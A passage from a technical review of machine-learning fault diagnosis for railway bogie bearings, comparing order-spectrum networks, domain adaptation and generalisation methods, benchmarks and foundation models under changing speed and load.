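| Liang and colleagues | Order spectrum and time–frequency image | 97.27% | 95.33% |
| TF-ResNet | Time–frequency image | 92.54% | 85.98% |
| TF-Swin-Transformer | Time–frequency image | 92.11% | 87.20% |
| 1D-CNN | Raw waveform | 89.22% | 76.64% |
| MpResCNN-BiLSTM-Attention | Raw waveform | 87.92% | 81.53% |
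| Spec+TF Dual-Branch Fusion | Order spectrum and time–frequency image | 86.83% | 81.69% |
| PFN–PGSA | Spectrum scaled by the inner-ring knock rate | 38.65% | 34.30% |

The network's accuracy on the Beijing pairs ranged from 96.05% to 99.21%, and it ranked first in 34 of the 36 tasks. Neither route explains this lead by itself. All seven models received the speed, load and location. The dual-branch model had the order spectrum as well as the image but did worse on the Beijing data than the two models with only the image. PFN–PGSA, which depends most directly on scaling out the speed, failed almost completely, which suggests a poor fit between the model and its training settings more than a flaw in the idea. Liang and colleagues tuned their own network but did not search for settings that suited each competitor. The competitors also went without the extra pretraining stage.

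The researchers do not claim that the difference between the models is statistically significant. They trained each model three times and calculated how often chance would produce such a consistent lead. Three runs allow only eight patterns of wins and losses, so the two-sided p-value could not fall below 2/8, or 0.25, even if one model won every run by 50 points. More runs would lower the p-value, but they would reuse the same recordings, so they would not show whether the lead holds on other bearings.

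### What each part contributes

Liang and colleagues removed or altered the parts one at a time to find out which mattered. They used one Beijing task, with test conditions of 20 and 40 Hz motor speed and no lateral load.

| Version of the network | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.13% | – |
| No condition token | 94.65% | 4.48 |
| No prior tokens | 92.94% | 6.19 |
| No alignment loss | 92.22% | 6.91 |
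| Trained with all orders 20% too high | 95.89% | 3.24 |
| Trained with the four orders swapped | 96.53% | 2.60 |
| Trained with random orders | 94.64% | 4.49 |
| Plain connections between layers | 94.81% | 4.32 |
| Time–frequency image only | 94.21% | 4.92 |
| Raw waveform only | 78.79% | 20.34 |
| Order spectrum only | 64.36% | 34.77 |

The task is fairly easy. As in the other 35 tasks, only the combinations of speed and load were new, and the complete network's score was close to the highest of the 36.

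Removing the condition token led to a loss of 4.48 points. This loss doesn't measure how much knowing the speed and load helps, because the token also holds the bearing's location and the speed still entered the network through the order spectrum. Replacing the network's special connections between layers with ordinary ones, a change unrelated to physics, led to a loss of about the same size.

Using the wrong characteristic orders is a better test because the network stays the same. Training with them lowered the score by 2.6 to 4.5 points, so the correct numbers seem to help. But the swapped version received the same four numbers in different slots, and nothing in the training ties a slot to a particular fault, so swapping them should only rename the slots. The score still fell by 2.6 points, which suggests that some of the loss in the other two versions is also unrelated to physics.

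The exact values of the four orders hardly mattered once the network was trained. Liang and colleagues shifted all four by up to 10% in either direction and retested the trained network, and its accuracy stayed at 99.1263% each time. A 10% shift moves the orders by about 0.5 on average, but the centre of the network's attention moved by only 0.05 to 0.06.

The order spectrum, which division by speed is supposed to improve, was the weakest input. Used alone, it found only 24% of the inner-ring faults in the axle box. The change of condition explains little of this, because accuracy was only 71% even on validation windows from the training conditions. Much of the problem is probably that the windows are short, covering less than half an axle turn at the lowest speed. It may also hurt that the spectrum ends at order 16, just below the second multiple of the axle box's outer-ring order, 16.14.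 Longer windows were not tested, so these results are a poor guide to how well an order spectrum over several axle turns could work.

The cage fault gives a stronger reason for doubt. At the two motor speeds in this test, a window covers only about a sixth or a third of a turn of the axle-box bearing's cage, so no window can show the fault repeating once per cage turn. Yet the complete network found 99.92% of the cage faults. It must have used some other trait of the signal, perhaps an effect of the damage on the ringing or a peculiarity of the one bearing or its mounting.

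The Beijing test can't distinguish between these explanations without specimen numbers. The task's 14,880 test windows appear to come from about 18 ten-second recordings. Half of the windows come from the gearbox, which has no healthy class, so on those windows the network only had to identify which fault was present.

### The second rig

The second dataset has one small ball bearing for each of five states. The rig ran all five bearings at three speeds, without load and at 10% of the rated torque.

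| Condition held out | Accuracy | Best competing model | Outer-ring recall | Healthy recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 rpm, no load | 97.73% | 93.60% | 95.33% | 98.00% |
| 1,200 rpm, 10% | 95.20% | 94.27% | 92.00% | 93.33% |
| 1,500 rpm, no load | 97.20% | 93.47% | 98.00% | 97.33% |
| 1,500 rpm, 10% | 96.80% | 92.53% | 100% | 92.00% |
| 1,800 rpm, no load | 92.00% | 77.73% | 84.00% | 100% |
| 1,800 rpm, 10% | 93.07% | 78.27% | 83.33% | 93.33% |

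At 1,800 rpm, the network missed about one in six outer-ring windows, although it had trained on that speed at the other load. It also outperformed the competing methods by the widest margin at this speed, 14 to 15 points.

The two misses had different causes. Without load, the outer-ring peak barely stood out from the background in the windows that the network misclassified. Under load, it stood out by about 5.6 decibels in both correctly and incorrectly classified windows, so the evidence was in the spectrum but the network did not use it properly. Of the 29 wrong answers under load, 25 were "cage fault".

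Liang and colleagues also covered parts of the order spectrum and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Under load, covering the parts with the most attention lowered confidence by about 0.02 on average, compared with almost 0.06 for parts picked at random. Without load, covering any part made almost no difference. A plot showing high attention at the right orders is therefore weak evidence that a network uses those orders for its diagnosis.

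Because each state was represented by only one bearing, the network may have achieved these scores partly by recognising the individual bearings rather than the faults. Even if the scores are accurate, the average healthy recall of 95.67% means that just over 4% of windows from healthy bearings would trigger false alarms. At that rate, an eight-car train would produce almost three false alarms a day even if the network analysed only one window per axle-box bearing per day.

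Calculation speed is a smaller obstacle. The network needs 22 milliseconds per window on a powerful workstation, and a new window begins every 32 milliseconds, so it can keep up with only one channel. Processing the seven channels selected on the Beijing rig one after another would take about 150 milliseconds. Analysing fewer windows would solve the problem, since a train does not need a new diagnosis every 32 milliseconds.

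### Where the approach breaks

Slip moves the peak away from its calculated order. Chai and colleagues measured intervals on a ball bearing that were up to 3.1% longer than calculated, which would move the Beijing outer-ring peak by about 0.25 orders. *Generalised envelope spectrum-based signal-to-noise objectives* (2024) allows for this by searching a band around each expected order instead of a single point. A wider band allows for more slip but includes more unrelated vibration.

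An error in the speed shifts every order by the same percentage. Both Liang datasets come from rigs, and the researchers took the speed from the experiment's record. *AttenResNet18* lists a measured speed signal among the Beijing data, so a test with measured speed was possible. Even on a rig, the actual speed can differ from the set speed. In *Multi-Fault Detection of Rolling Element Bearings under Harsh Working Condition*, oil pressure fluctuations kept a test bench for locomotive bearings from holding its nominal speed of 400 rpm.

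An outdated wheel diameter shifts the orders if a program calculates the axle's rotation from the train's speed. If the wheel has lost 5% of its diameter since the value was last updated, an outer-ring peak at 8.07 orders appears at about 8.5. A sensor that counts axle turns avoids this error. Without a speed signal, the program has to estimate the speed from the vibration, and any mistake in the estimate shifts the orders in the same way.

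Computing an order spectrum doesn't require the bearing's geometry, but identifying which fault caused a peak does. A peak near order 8 means a damaged outer ring in the Beijing axle box (8.07) but a damaged inner ring in the gearbox bearing (7.89). A replacement axle-box bearing with 18 rollers instead of 19 and otherwise the same proportions would have an outer-ring order of 7.65. Liang and colleagues say that a new geometry requires new characteristic orders. Their test suggests that this may not be enough, because altering the orders hardly affected the trained network's output. The network had trained on only two sets of orders, one per bearing type, and probably needs data from many geometries before it can use a new set.

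Some faults have no fixed order. If the 3 kHz current peak of the short-circuited Beijing motor stays at the same frequency when the speed changes, as the healthy motor's peaks do, dividing by the motor speed would put it at order 150 when the motor turns at 20 Hz and at order 50 when it turns at 60 Hz. The division would then create the shift it is meant to remove. Poor lubrication can roughen the vibration without any regular knock, and Wen and colleagues found bearing defects that produced no knock at any speed they tried. A classifier for a whole bogie therefore needs the ordinary spectrum as well as the order spectrum.

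Physical rules built into training have the same blind spot. *Physics-Informed Multimodal Bearing Fault Classification under Variable Operating Conditions using Transfer Learning* (2025) adds a penalty whenever a network names a ring fault but the envelope spectrum lacks the matching peak:

P = T − A if the peak height A is below the threshold T, and 0 otherwise.

The training loss is the classification error plus λ times the average penalty, where λ sets how much the physics counts. If a damaged ring produces no clear peak, the penalty raises the loss for the correct answer. A and T do not depend on the network, and the network changes P only when its predicted class changes. Gradient descent cannot learn from such a jump unless the program replaces the predicted class with its probability. Even with the fault frequencies built in, the method still relies on transfer learning, in this case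 further training of an existing network on data from the new condition.

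## Training for conditions missing from the data

Converting frequencies to orders removes the effect of speed on the knock rate, but not the effects of load and resonances. Another option is to train the classifier to be less sensitive to new conditions. Methods for doing this treat each operating condition as a "domain" and differ mainly in the data they need.

| Approach | Labelled data | Data from the new condition |
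|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | All known conditions, mixed together | None |
| Domain adaptation | One or more known conditions | Unlabelled recordings |
| Domain generalisation | Several known conditions | None |
| Few-shot fine-tuning | Known conditions or other machines | A few labelled recordings per fault |

Domain adaptation requires data from the new condition before the classifier is used there. The data need no fault labels, but most methods assume that they include faults. Azari et al. (2025) point out that often only healthy data exist from a new condition, which restricts most of these methods to offline use. For example, a week of rush-hour runs on a metro line may yield thousands of signal windows from healthy bearings and none from a damaged one. Han and colleagues add in their survey that adaptation depends on identifying the condition precisely.

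Domain generalisation avoids both problems but needs recordings of every fault in several conditions. *Domain-Aware Hierarchical Contrastive Learning for Semi-Supervised Generalization Fault Diagnosis* (2026) relaxes this requirement. Its training data include one condition with fault labels and two without, and the test uses a fourth.

### Making features agree across conditions

A neural classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns a window into a list of numbers z called features, and a final part that turns the features into a fault class. Many methods add a penalty to the ordinary classification error when the features differ between conditions:

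L = L_fault + λ · L_difference

The weight λ sets how much the agreement counts.

One such penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the average features of two conditions:

MMD² = ‖ (1/n) Σ φ(z_i) − (1/m) Σ φ(z′_j) ‖²

Here z_1 to z_n are the features of n windows from a known condition, and z′_1 to z′_m are those of m windows from the new one. φ expands each list of features into many more quantities, so the comparison covers the spread and shape of the values as well as their average. The formula contains no fault labels, so unlabelled recordings are enough.

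This can help in the earlier example with invented RMS values. At 600 rpm, a healthy bearing had a value of 0.36 and a faulty one 0.72, averaging 0.54. At 1,000 rpm, the values were 1.00 and 2.00, averaging 1.50. If the extractor learns to divide each value by the average at its own speed, healthy bearings get 0.67 and faulty ones 1.33 at both speeds, and the MMD is zero. A threshold of 1, learned from labelled data at 600 rpm, then also works at 1,000 rpm.

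Adversarial training replaces the distance with an opponent. A second classifier tries to recognise the operating condition from the features, while the extractor learns features that make this harder. A gradient reversal layer between them passes the features on unchanged but multiplies the gradient, the signal that tells each weight how to change, by −λ on its way back. The extractor's weights θ therefore change as follows, where μ is the step size:

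θ ← θ − μ · (∂L_fault/∂θ − λ · ∂L_condition/∂θ)

Training adjusts the extractor to reduce errors in classifying the fault and increase errors in classifying the operating condition. If the condition classifier then does no better than chance, it can no longer detect the condition from the features. This version needs a condition label for every training window.

Contrastive losses compare individual windows. A common form, the triplet loss, uses a window a, a window p with the same fault from another condition, and a window n with a different fault:

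L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Here d is the distance between the features of two windows and m is a safety margin. For example, a and p could be windows with an outer-ring fault at motor speeds of 20 and 60 Hz, and n a window with an inner-ring fault at 20 Hz. The loss pulls a and p together and pushes n away until n is at least m farther from a than p is. It needs the fault class of every window, so it suits domain generalisation better than adaptation.

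### Generating data for unseen conditions

Synthetic data enlarge the training set instead of constraining the features. Tu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Frequency Guidance into Multi-source Domain Generalization for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, split the Fourier transform of a signal into amplitude, the strength of each frequency, and phase, its timing. They assume that the amplitude mostly reflects the condition and the phase mostly reflects the fault. A simple way to use this idea is to combine the phase of a window x_A with the amplitude of a window x_B from another condition:

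x_new = F⁻¹(amplitude of x_B, phase of x_A)

F⁻¹ turns the result back into a signal. Tu and colleagues instead train two networks, one to shift the amplitude towards another operating condition and one to adjust the phase.

The assumption is doubtful when speed changes. The plot that motivates it shows inner-ring faults of three sizes in the CWRU data, where amplitudes differed between sizes but phases did not. Changing the speed moves a fault's peaks to other frequencies, and the method treats the strength of each frequency as a trait of the operating condition.

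Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Fault Diagnosis Under Distribution Shifts Induced by Unseen Working Conditions*, generate whole windows for unseen conditions with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic signals step by step. They also add adversarial samples, which are real windows altered slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error:

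x_adv = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

The small number ε limits the change. The researchers report accurate diagnosis in unseen conditions on two planetary-gearbox datasets.

A generator can only extrapolate from the conditions in its training data. In the vehicle model of Guan and colleagues, worn wheels excited the wheelset's natural frequency at 300 km/h. A generator trained only on slower runs has no data about that resonance.

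### A bound on the error in a new condition

A classical bound explains what feature matching can and cannot achieve. In the notation used earlier for the error R of a classifier f, the two-class version in *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) is:

R_new(f) ≤ R_known(f) + d(known, new) + min{E_known|y_known(x) − y_new(x)|, E_new|y_known(x) − y_new(x)|}

- R_known(f) is the error in the condition with labelled data, which ordinary training reduces.
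- d(known, new) measures how much the inputs differ. It is the largest gap between the two conditions in how often any yes-or-no rule from a fixed family answers "yes".
- The last term measures how often the same input has a different correct answer in the two conditions. The functions y_known and y_new give the correct class as 0 or 1, and E is the average over the windows of a condition.

The earlier classifier, which tells outer-ring from inner-ring faults by their knock rate, was trained at motor speeds of 20 and 40 Hz. The highest rate in training is 65.4 knocks per second, and the lowest rate at 60 Hz is 72.4. The rule "more than 70 knocks per second" therefore separates the 60 Hz data perfectly from the training data, so d is 1 and the bound allows any error. If the input is instead the number of knocks per shaft turn, and both faults are equally common at each speed, the last two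 terms are zero. The bound then guarantees no errors at 60 Hz in the noise-free example.

The last term is harder to reduce. It is above zero when the same knock rate indicates different faults at different speeds, as in the earlier example of 44 and 60 Hz. Feature matching can even create this conflict by mapping outer-ring faults at the new speed onto inner-ring faults at the old one. The features would match perfectly and the training error would be zero, but the classifier would identify the wrong part. Without labels from the new condition, the training loss would not reflect this mistake.

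### When fault rates differ between conditions

Matching features can also cause errors when one condition contains more faults than another. In the RMS example, suppose the unlabelled recordings at 1,000 rpm come only from healthy bearings, so their average is 1.00 instead of 1.50. Dividing by this average puts every healthy bearing at 1.00, on the threshold, and a little noise would trigger false alarms for half of them.

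The problem arises with any type of network. If the features have identical distributions in two conditions, the classifier labels the same share of windows faulty in both. Suppose half of the windows from a test rig come from faulty bearings, but only 1% of the windows from trains in service do. A classifier that makes no errors on the rig would label half of the service windows faulty, so at least 49% of all service windows would be false alarms.

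*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general version that also covers imperfect matching. If the class shares Y differ between the conditions by at least as much as the features Z do, then

R_known(f) + R_new(f) ≥ ½ · (d_JS(Y_known, Y_new) − d_JS(Z_known, Z_new))²

Here d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions, which ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. For fault shares of 50% and 1%, it is about 0.53. With perfectly matched features, the two errors must therefore add up to at least 14%. The direct count above gives 49% for the same case, so the theorem can greatly understate the error.

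Adversarial training can erase the signs of a fault. Suppose an operator has equal numbers of windows from slow test runs, where 50% are faulty, and from normal service, where 1% are. Then 50 out of every 51 faulty windows come from slow runs. Signs of a fault therefore help the condition classifier recognise slow runs, so the extractor learns to remove them.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that matching features overall is fundamentally flawed when class proportions differ between conditions. It is better to match them within each class, for example healthy windows with healthy windows. Domain generalisation has the labels needed to do this, whereas domain adaptation has to guess them in the new condition, using a classifier that may not work there yet.

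### Pooled training as the baseline

Pooled training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), mixes the labelled windows from all known conditions and minimises the average error with no extra penalty. It is simpler than domain generalisation and uses the same labelled data. Training on varied data makes the model less likely to learn some bad rules. For instance, if the pool includes motor speeds of 44 and 60 Hz, the rule "72 knocks per second means an outer-ring fault" fails on part of the training data.

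Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven datasets outside fault diagnosis. They found that the pooled-training baseline, when carefully implemented, matched the best results on all seven.

Fault diagnosis has a similar benchmark, *Domain generalization for cross-domain fault diagnosis*, in which Zhao, Zio and Shen (2024) tested existing methods on eight public datasets and two of their own. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) reproduce the benchmark's results for the Paderborn bearings in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*. Each of the four Paderborn conditions served in turn as the unseen one, and the table combines two of the conditions at 1,500 rpm.

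| Method | Main idea | 900 rpm, 0.7 N·m | 1,500 rpm, 0.7 N·m | 1,500 rpm, 0.1 N·m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Pooled training | 32.47% | 76.94% | 98.65% | 71.24% |
| DCORAL | Matching correlations between features | 39.45% | 75.24% | 99.04% | 72.24% |
| DANN | Adversarial training | 38.76% | 75.04% | 98.19% | 71.75% |
| CNN-C | Pulling each class towards a centre | 34.72% | 73.86% | 98.35% | 70.20% |
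| DDC | MMD | 31.77% | 75.11% | 97.75% | 69.93% |
| IEDGNet | Triplet loss | 31.89% | 76.08% | 95.40% | 69.86% |
| CCDG | Contrastive loss | 28.17% | 76.67% | 97.72% | 69.81% |
| DGNIS | Shared and condition-specific features | 25.65% | 66.03% | 70.22% | 56.98% |

Only two of the seven specialised methods beat pooled training, by 1.00 and 0.51 points. The other five did worse, one of them by 14 points.

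The methods fail when the 900 rpm condition is the unseen one because all three known conditions have a speed of 1,500 rpm. They can learn from these conditions which features stay stable when the load changes, but not which stay stable when the speed changes. Domain generalisation therefore needs training data with several values of whatever will change in service, and conditions that differ only in other ways do not help much.

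All these scores come from condition-wise splits, so familiar bearings may have inflated them, as Vieira and colleagues found on the same data.

### Choosing settings with the test data

Test data leaks when researchers choose a method's settings, such as the weight λ, the step size or the number of training rounds, by their score in the "unseen" condition, just as it does when they pick the best of many models on the test set.

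Suppose 20 settings of a method would all reach 70% accuracy on average in new conditions, and chance scatters their scores on one test with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the 20 would then score about 77.5% on average, 7.5 points higher by chance alone. By comparison, the best specialised method in the Paderborn benchmark gained one point.

Validation windows from the known conditions avoid this inflation, but they are a poor guide for choosing settings, as Liang and colleagues' validation scores showed. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes the same weakness and a large gap between the two ways of choosing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a domain generalisation method as incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings. They also ask researchers to disclose any choice made with test data.

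Withholding a known condition for validation is fairer but reduces the training data. In the Paderborn test, it would leave two conditions for training instead of three.

In the 2026 conference paper *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik tune their classical models by cross-validation on the known data only. Their six test scenarios on the CWRU and Paderborn data include changes of load, operating condition and bearing. For each scenario, they report the model and computing budget with the best classification results. If those results come from the test data, selecting the best ones again inflates the reported performance a little.

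### Speed against load on a gearbox

Even a method designed for new conditions can learn features tied to the old ones. *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis* tested this on a gearbox with a method called meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG), which rehearses a change of condition during training. It divides the known conditions into groups A and B and minimises

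L_A(θ) + γ · L_B(θ − α · ∇L_A(θ))

L_A and L_B are the classification errors on the two groups, and γ sets how much the error on group B counts. The second bracket contains the network's weights after one training step of size α on group A. The method therefore favours steps on A that also reduce the error on B.

The researchers trained the network on healthy gears and three gear faults under two steady conditions. These conditions were 1,500 and 2,000 rpm at a load of 20 N·m in the speed experiment, and 15 and 20 N·m at 1,000 rpm in the load experiment. During the test, the gearbox went from one condition to the other and back, and a fault appeared during this sequence.

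| Experiment | Original network | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Changing load | 100% | 100% |
| Changing speed, broken tooth | 80% | 95% |

The researchers suspect that the original network's final layers had come to rely on features specific to the two training speeds. A map of the extracted features supports this. The windows still formed separate groups by condition as well as by fault, so MLDG had not removed information about the condition from the features.

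Their remedy has two stages. They first train the whole network with MLDG, then freeze the extractor and replace the final layers with a much simpler classifier. It receives the 64 features of a window plus 100 random combinations of them, which stay fixed. Only the output weights β remain to be learned, and a single calculation gives them:

β = (EᵀE + σI)⁻¹ EᵀY

E contains the 164 values for every training window, Y contains the correct classes, I is the identity matrix, and σ sets the penalty on large weights. The same classifier performed poorly on raw vibration, so the MLDG extractor was still useful.

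This test is easier than one at a new speed, because both steady speeds were in the training data and only the transitions were new. The training data are also less varied than their size suggests, because each window starts 64 readings after the previous one, so the 1,984 windows per state and condition cover only about ten seconds of signal. The researchers did not retrain the original type of final layers on the frozen features, so the 15-point gain could come from the retraining or from the simpler classifier.

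### From laboratory rigs to freight wheelsets

When a diagnosis model is moved to another machine, the bearing, housing and sensor change along with the speed. *Interpretable Modulated Differentiable STFT and Physics-informed Balanced Spectrum Metric* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2024) attempts such a transfer to wheelset bearings of heavy-haul freight trains, using labelled data from small laboratory rigs and unlabelled data from a wheelset test platform built by CRRC Qingdao Sifang. The platform applies vertical and sideways loads while a fan blows at 8 to 10 metres per second to imitate crosswind. The speed rose from 60 to 120 km/h in half of the tests and fell from 120 to 60 km/h in the others.

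A short-time Fourier transform cuts a window into frames and computes a spectrum for each. Frame length involves the same trade-off as window length. He and colleagues let the network learn a separate frame length for each position in the window, with an extra loss term that favors concentrated spectra. They then match the laboratory and wheelset data using a joint version of MMD, which compares the features together with the network's predicted classes.

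The method averaged 96.97% accuracy over six transfers, each with four classes, where guessing would give 25%. Seventeen other methods averaged between 30.88% and 74.37%. Among the standard adaptation methods, DDC reached 50.03%, DANN 39.53% and DCORAL 32.28%.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the signal processing, not the matching. In a separate comparison, the researchers combined an adaptation network with three ways of setting the frames. Frame lengths chosen by hand averaged about 45%, a single learned length 84%, and varying learned lengths 97%.

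The unlabelled data make the task easier than it would be on a railway. They contain 100 windows from each of the four states, the same shares as in the laboratory data. Building such a balanced set requires already knowing which bearings are faulty. With 1% faults, as in the earlier example, the matching itself could cause errors. The unlabelled training windows and the test windows also come from the same platform data, so the network may have learned from the same bearings used to test it.

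The paper lists 400 training and 3,600 test samples but no validation set, so it is unclear how the researchers chose the settings. Its results for one of the six transfers range from 94.81% to 97.31% across experiments, so differences of two or three points between methods mean little. The lead of the paper's method over the others is far larger.

He and colleagues also had to train separate models for acceleration and braking. A train would need a way to switch between them.

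### Foundation models with the condition as an input

A foundation model is a large network that researchers train on broad data and then adjust for particular tasks. Zou and colleagues built one for bearings from ten public datasets. Its inputs are the vibration, the speed, the load, the sampling rate, and the bearing's dimensions and characteristic frequencies. Its core is LLaMA, a language model with about three billion weights. Zou's group keeps those weights frozen and trains small additions to them, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

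The model also uses gradient reversal, but the opponent predicts numbers that describe the machine and its condition instead of choosing from a list of known conditions. An arbitrary combination of speed and load therefore doesn't need its own category.

Zou and colleagues withheld one condition at a time in 26 tests on seven of the datasets, and the model scored above 80% in 17 of them. When they withheld the 900 rpm condition of the Paderborn data, it scored 64.93%, compared with 39.45% for the best method in the benchmark. At 1,500 rpm and 0.1 N·m, it scored 94.15%, 4.5 points below pooled training. The comparison does not show how much the condition input helped, because the model also learned from nine other datasets.

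The researchers conclude that the model works well between known conditions and fails at or beyond their edges. Their results only partly support this. One dataset covers speeds from 20 to 80 turns per second, and the model did better at the lowest speed (87.84%) than at 40 (56.84%) or 65 (62.92%), both inside the range. The lowest score, 53.57%, was for the middle speed and load in the XJTU data from Xi'an Jiaotong University. Those data come from run-to-failure tests that used different bearings in each condition, so withholding a condition also withheld its bearings. This may explain the low score better than the speed or load does.

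Performance fell much further on new machines. When Zou and colleagues withheld each of ten datasets from training in turn, accuracy on the withheld data was below 50% for nine of them, including 20.26% for XJTU. Fine-tuning with five labelled windows per fault in each of up to three conditions raised accuracy on XJTU to 95.63%, but two other datasets stayed at about 60% or below. A railway that introduces a new bogie may not have even five recordings of each fault.

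Giving a model the operating condition cannot help if the signal contains almost no trace of the fault. In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Generalize Across Load?*, Silva (2026) trained models to count broken rotor bars, from zero to four, using the current of a small laboratory motor. This fault also occurs in traction motors. Silva compared a small neural network with MOMENT, a foundation model for time series, and kept each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set.

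| Method | Loads mostly between the training loads | Lighter loads than in training |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 82% | 22% |
| MOMENT, frozen, with a simple classifier | 59% | 29% |
| MOMENT, frozen, with a language model | 62% | 30% |
| MOMENT, adapted with LoRA, with a language model | 82% | Not tested |

Guessing would give 20%. The adapted foundation model only matched the small network, although it took about 500 times as long per window. It did better at 4 N·m, just above the highest training load, where it classified about 70% of windows correctly, compared with 47% for the small network.

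The failure at light load occurs because the peaks that broken bars add to the current are weaker and closer to the supply frequency f. The nearest peaks are at (1 − 2s)f and (1 + 2s)f, where the slip s is the fraction by which the rotor lags behind the motor's rotating magnetic field. Slip grows with load. At 4 N·m, the lower peak was 4.7 Hz below the 60 Hz supply frequency and 16.9 decibels stronger with four broken bars than with none. At 0.5 N·m, it was only 0.5 Hz below and 2.4 decibels stronger.

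Silva also tried two of the remedies on the small network at light load. Adapting its internal averages to unlabelled data from the new loads left the accuracy at 23%, and adding the slip as an input gave 21%. These were preliminary runs on a single motor, but the results are consistent with the physics. An operator could avoid part of the problem by looking for broken bars only when a train leaves a platform, because its motors pull hard then.

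## Working without condition labels

Order spectra require the shaft speed, adversarial training requires the operating condition of every training window, and a leave-one-condition-out test requires knowing which recordings to withhold. When some or all of this information is missing, the methods a developer can still use depend on which recordings have a condition label.

| Recordings with a label | Training | Testing |
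|---|---|---|
| All | Speed and load can be inputs | One score for every condition |
| Training data only | Methods that use conditions still work, but the finished classifier can't need the label | One overall score, unless the tester estimates the conditions |
| Some | The labelled part can teach a program to estimate the condition | The labelled part can check those estimates |
| None | Only estimated speeds or inferred groups | Scores for estimated or inferred groups |

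Most of the laboratory studies so far belong in the first row. PHM Society's *Data Challenge 2026* (2026), a contest on the motor of a subway ticket gate, is an example of the second. Entrants had to predict how long the gate would keep working rather than name a fault. They received 48 runs to failure, 16 for each of three combinations of velocity, acceleration and deceleration, and then 19 test runs with the combination unlabelled. All the test combinations also occurred in training, so the contest tested whether a model could do without the label, not whether it could handle an unseen condition. The files also include the motor's commanded and measured velocity, so a program could probably work out much of the missing label.

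Labels for even a small share of the data can help. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) used photographs of birds in which the background misleads the classifier. Pooled training scored 62.9% on the worst group. Group labels for a random tenth of the training data raised this to 73.4%, and labels for half of it to 80.9%. Nobody knows whether the gain would be as large for vibration data.

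### The 2024 Beijing data challenge

The 2024 data challenge on the Beijing bogie rig belongs in the third row. It drew 160 teams, according to Central South University's *Our School's Students Achieve Third Place* (2024). Rico and colleagues report that the organisers gave condition labels only for the preliminary training and test sets.

Aimiyekagbon and colleagues reproduce the organisers' index, which lists the health state and operating condition of each preliminary recording. Each cell below holds 17 recordings, one healthy and 16 with a single fault.

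| Lateral load | 20 Hz | 40 Hz | 60 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 kN | Training (1–17) | Training (18–34) | Training (35–51) |
| 0 kN | Test (52–68) | Test (86–102) | Test (120–136) |
| +10 kN | Test (69–85) | Test (103–119) | Test (137–153) |

In the preliminary stage, the training set covers all three motor speeds at one lateral load, and the test set covers the same speeds at the other two loads. The F1 score of 0.79 that Aimiyekagbon and colleagues reached for naming the exact fault therefore measures performance under new loads but not at new speeds.

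Even this was hard for some classifiers. In *A WT-ResNet Based Fault Diagnosis Model*, Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) turned the signals into time–frequency images and trained an image network on them. The network scored above 90% for most of the training on a validation set made from a fifth of the training data. On the separate test set it scored 69.61%, which matches 71 of the 102 recordings in the preliminary test. The validation images came from the same three conditions as the training images, so they could not reveal the drop.

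The final test set has 252 samples, six for each of 42 health states. The two new loads at three speeds would again give six samples per state, but entrants had no condition labels to confirm that these were the conditions used. Whatever the loads were, the final set could not test a new speed, because the rig's data contain only three speeds and the preliminary training set includes all of them.

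### Reading the speed from the signal

A developer can often recover the speed from the recording itself. An induction motor, the type on the Beijing rig, follows the frequency of its supply current, minus the slip:

f_r = (1 − s) · f_main / p

Here f_r is the motor's rotation frequency, f_main is the frequency of the strongest peak in the current, s is the slip as a fraction, and p is the number of magnetic pole pairs. When the motor brakes the train, the rotor turns faster than the magnetic field, so s is negative.

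Rico and colleagues take the speed from the main frequency of one motor-current channel, plus or minus the slip frequency. This was easy because their rig has only three speeds, far enough apart to distinguish in a one-second window. A train's speed varies continuously, so a program on a train has to estimate the speed rather than choose from three values.

Slip limits the accuracy of such a speed estimate. In Silva's tests on a small motor with broken rotor bars, the distance between the side peaks and the supply frequency implies a slip of 0.4% at a torque of 0.5 N·m and 3.9% at 4 N·m. A program that ignores slip would overestimate that motor's speed by up to about 4%, with the largest error at the highest torque.

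Without a current sensor, the program has to estimate the speed from peaks in the vibration spectrum, such as the one at the gear-mesh frequency. With the 16-tooth gear on the Beijing rig, a 1 Hz error in locating that peak changes the estimate by only 0.06 turns per second. But the program needs the number of teeth and has to find the right peak.

The strongest peaks in a vibration spectrum may come from other machinery on the vehicle, which makes them unreliable for estimating its speed. Aimiyekagbon and colleagues recorded vibration on the MONOCAB, a vehicle that balances on one rail with the help of two gyroscopes. Multiples of the gyroscopes' spin frequency dominated the spectrum, and the gyroscopes turn at a steady 4,800 revolutions per minute once they are up to speed. A program that estimated the vehicle's speed from those peaks would give the same result whether the vehicle was moving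 or not. On an ordinary train, a compressor or a cooling fan could cause the same error.

### Why load is harder to recover

A change in speed moves the peaks in a vibration spectrum, and a program can measure a peak's position without knowing its expected strength. Load mainly changes the strength of the vibration, which also depends on the defect, the wheels and the sensor's mounting. A program therefore can't determine from a stronger peak alone whether the load has increased or the damage has grown.

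Motor torque is a partial exception because it raises the motor's slip, which a program can calculate as the difference between the supply frequency, taken from the current, and the true rotation frequency, taken from the gear mesh. But torque is only one part of the load on a bogie. Full cars load the bogies even when the train is standing at a platform with no motor torque, and a curve presses the wheels sideways whether or not the motors are pulling. Entrants in the final stage had no comparable clue to the lateral load on the Beijing rig.

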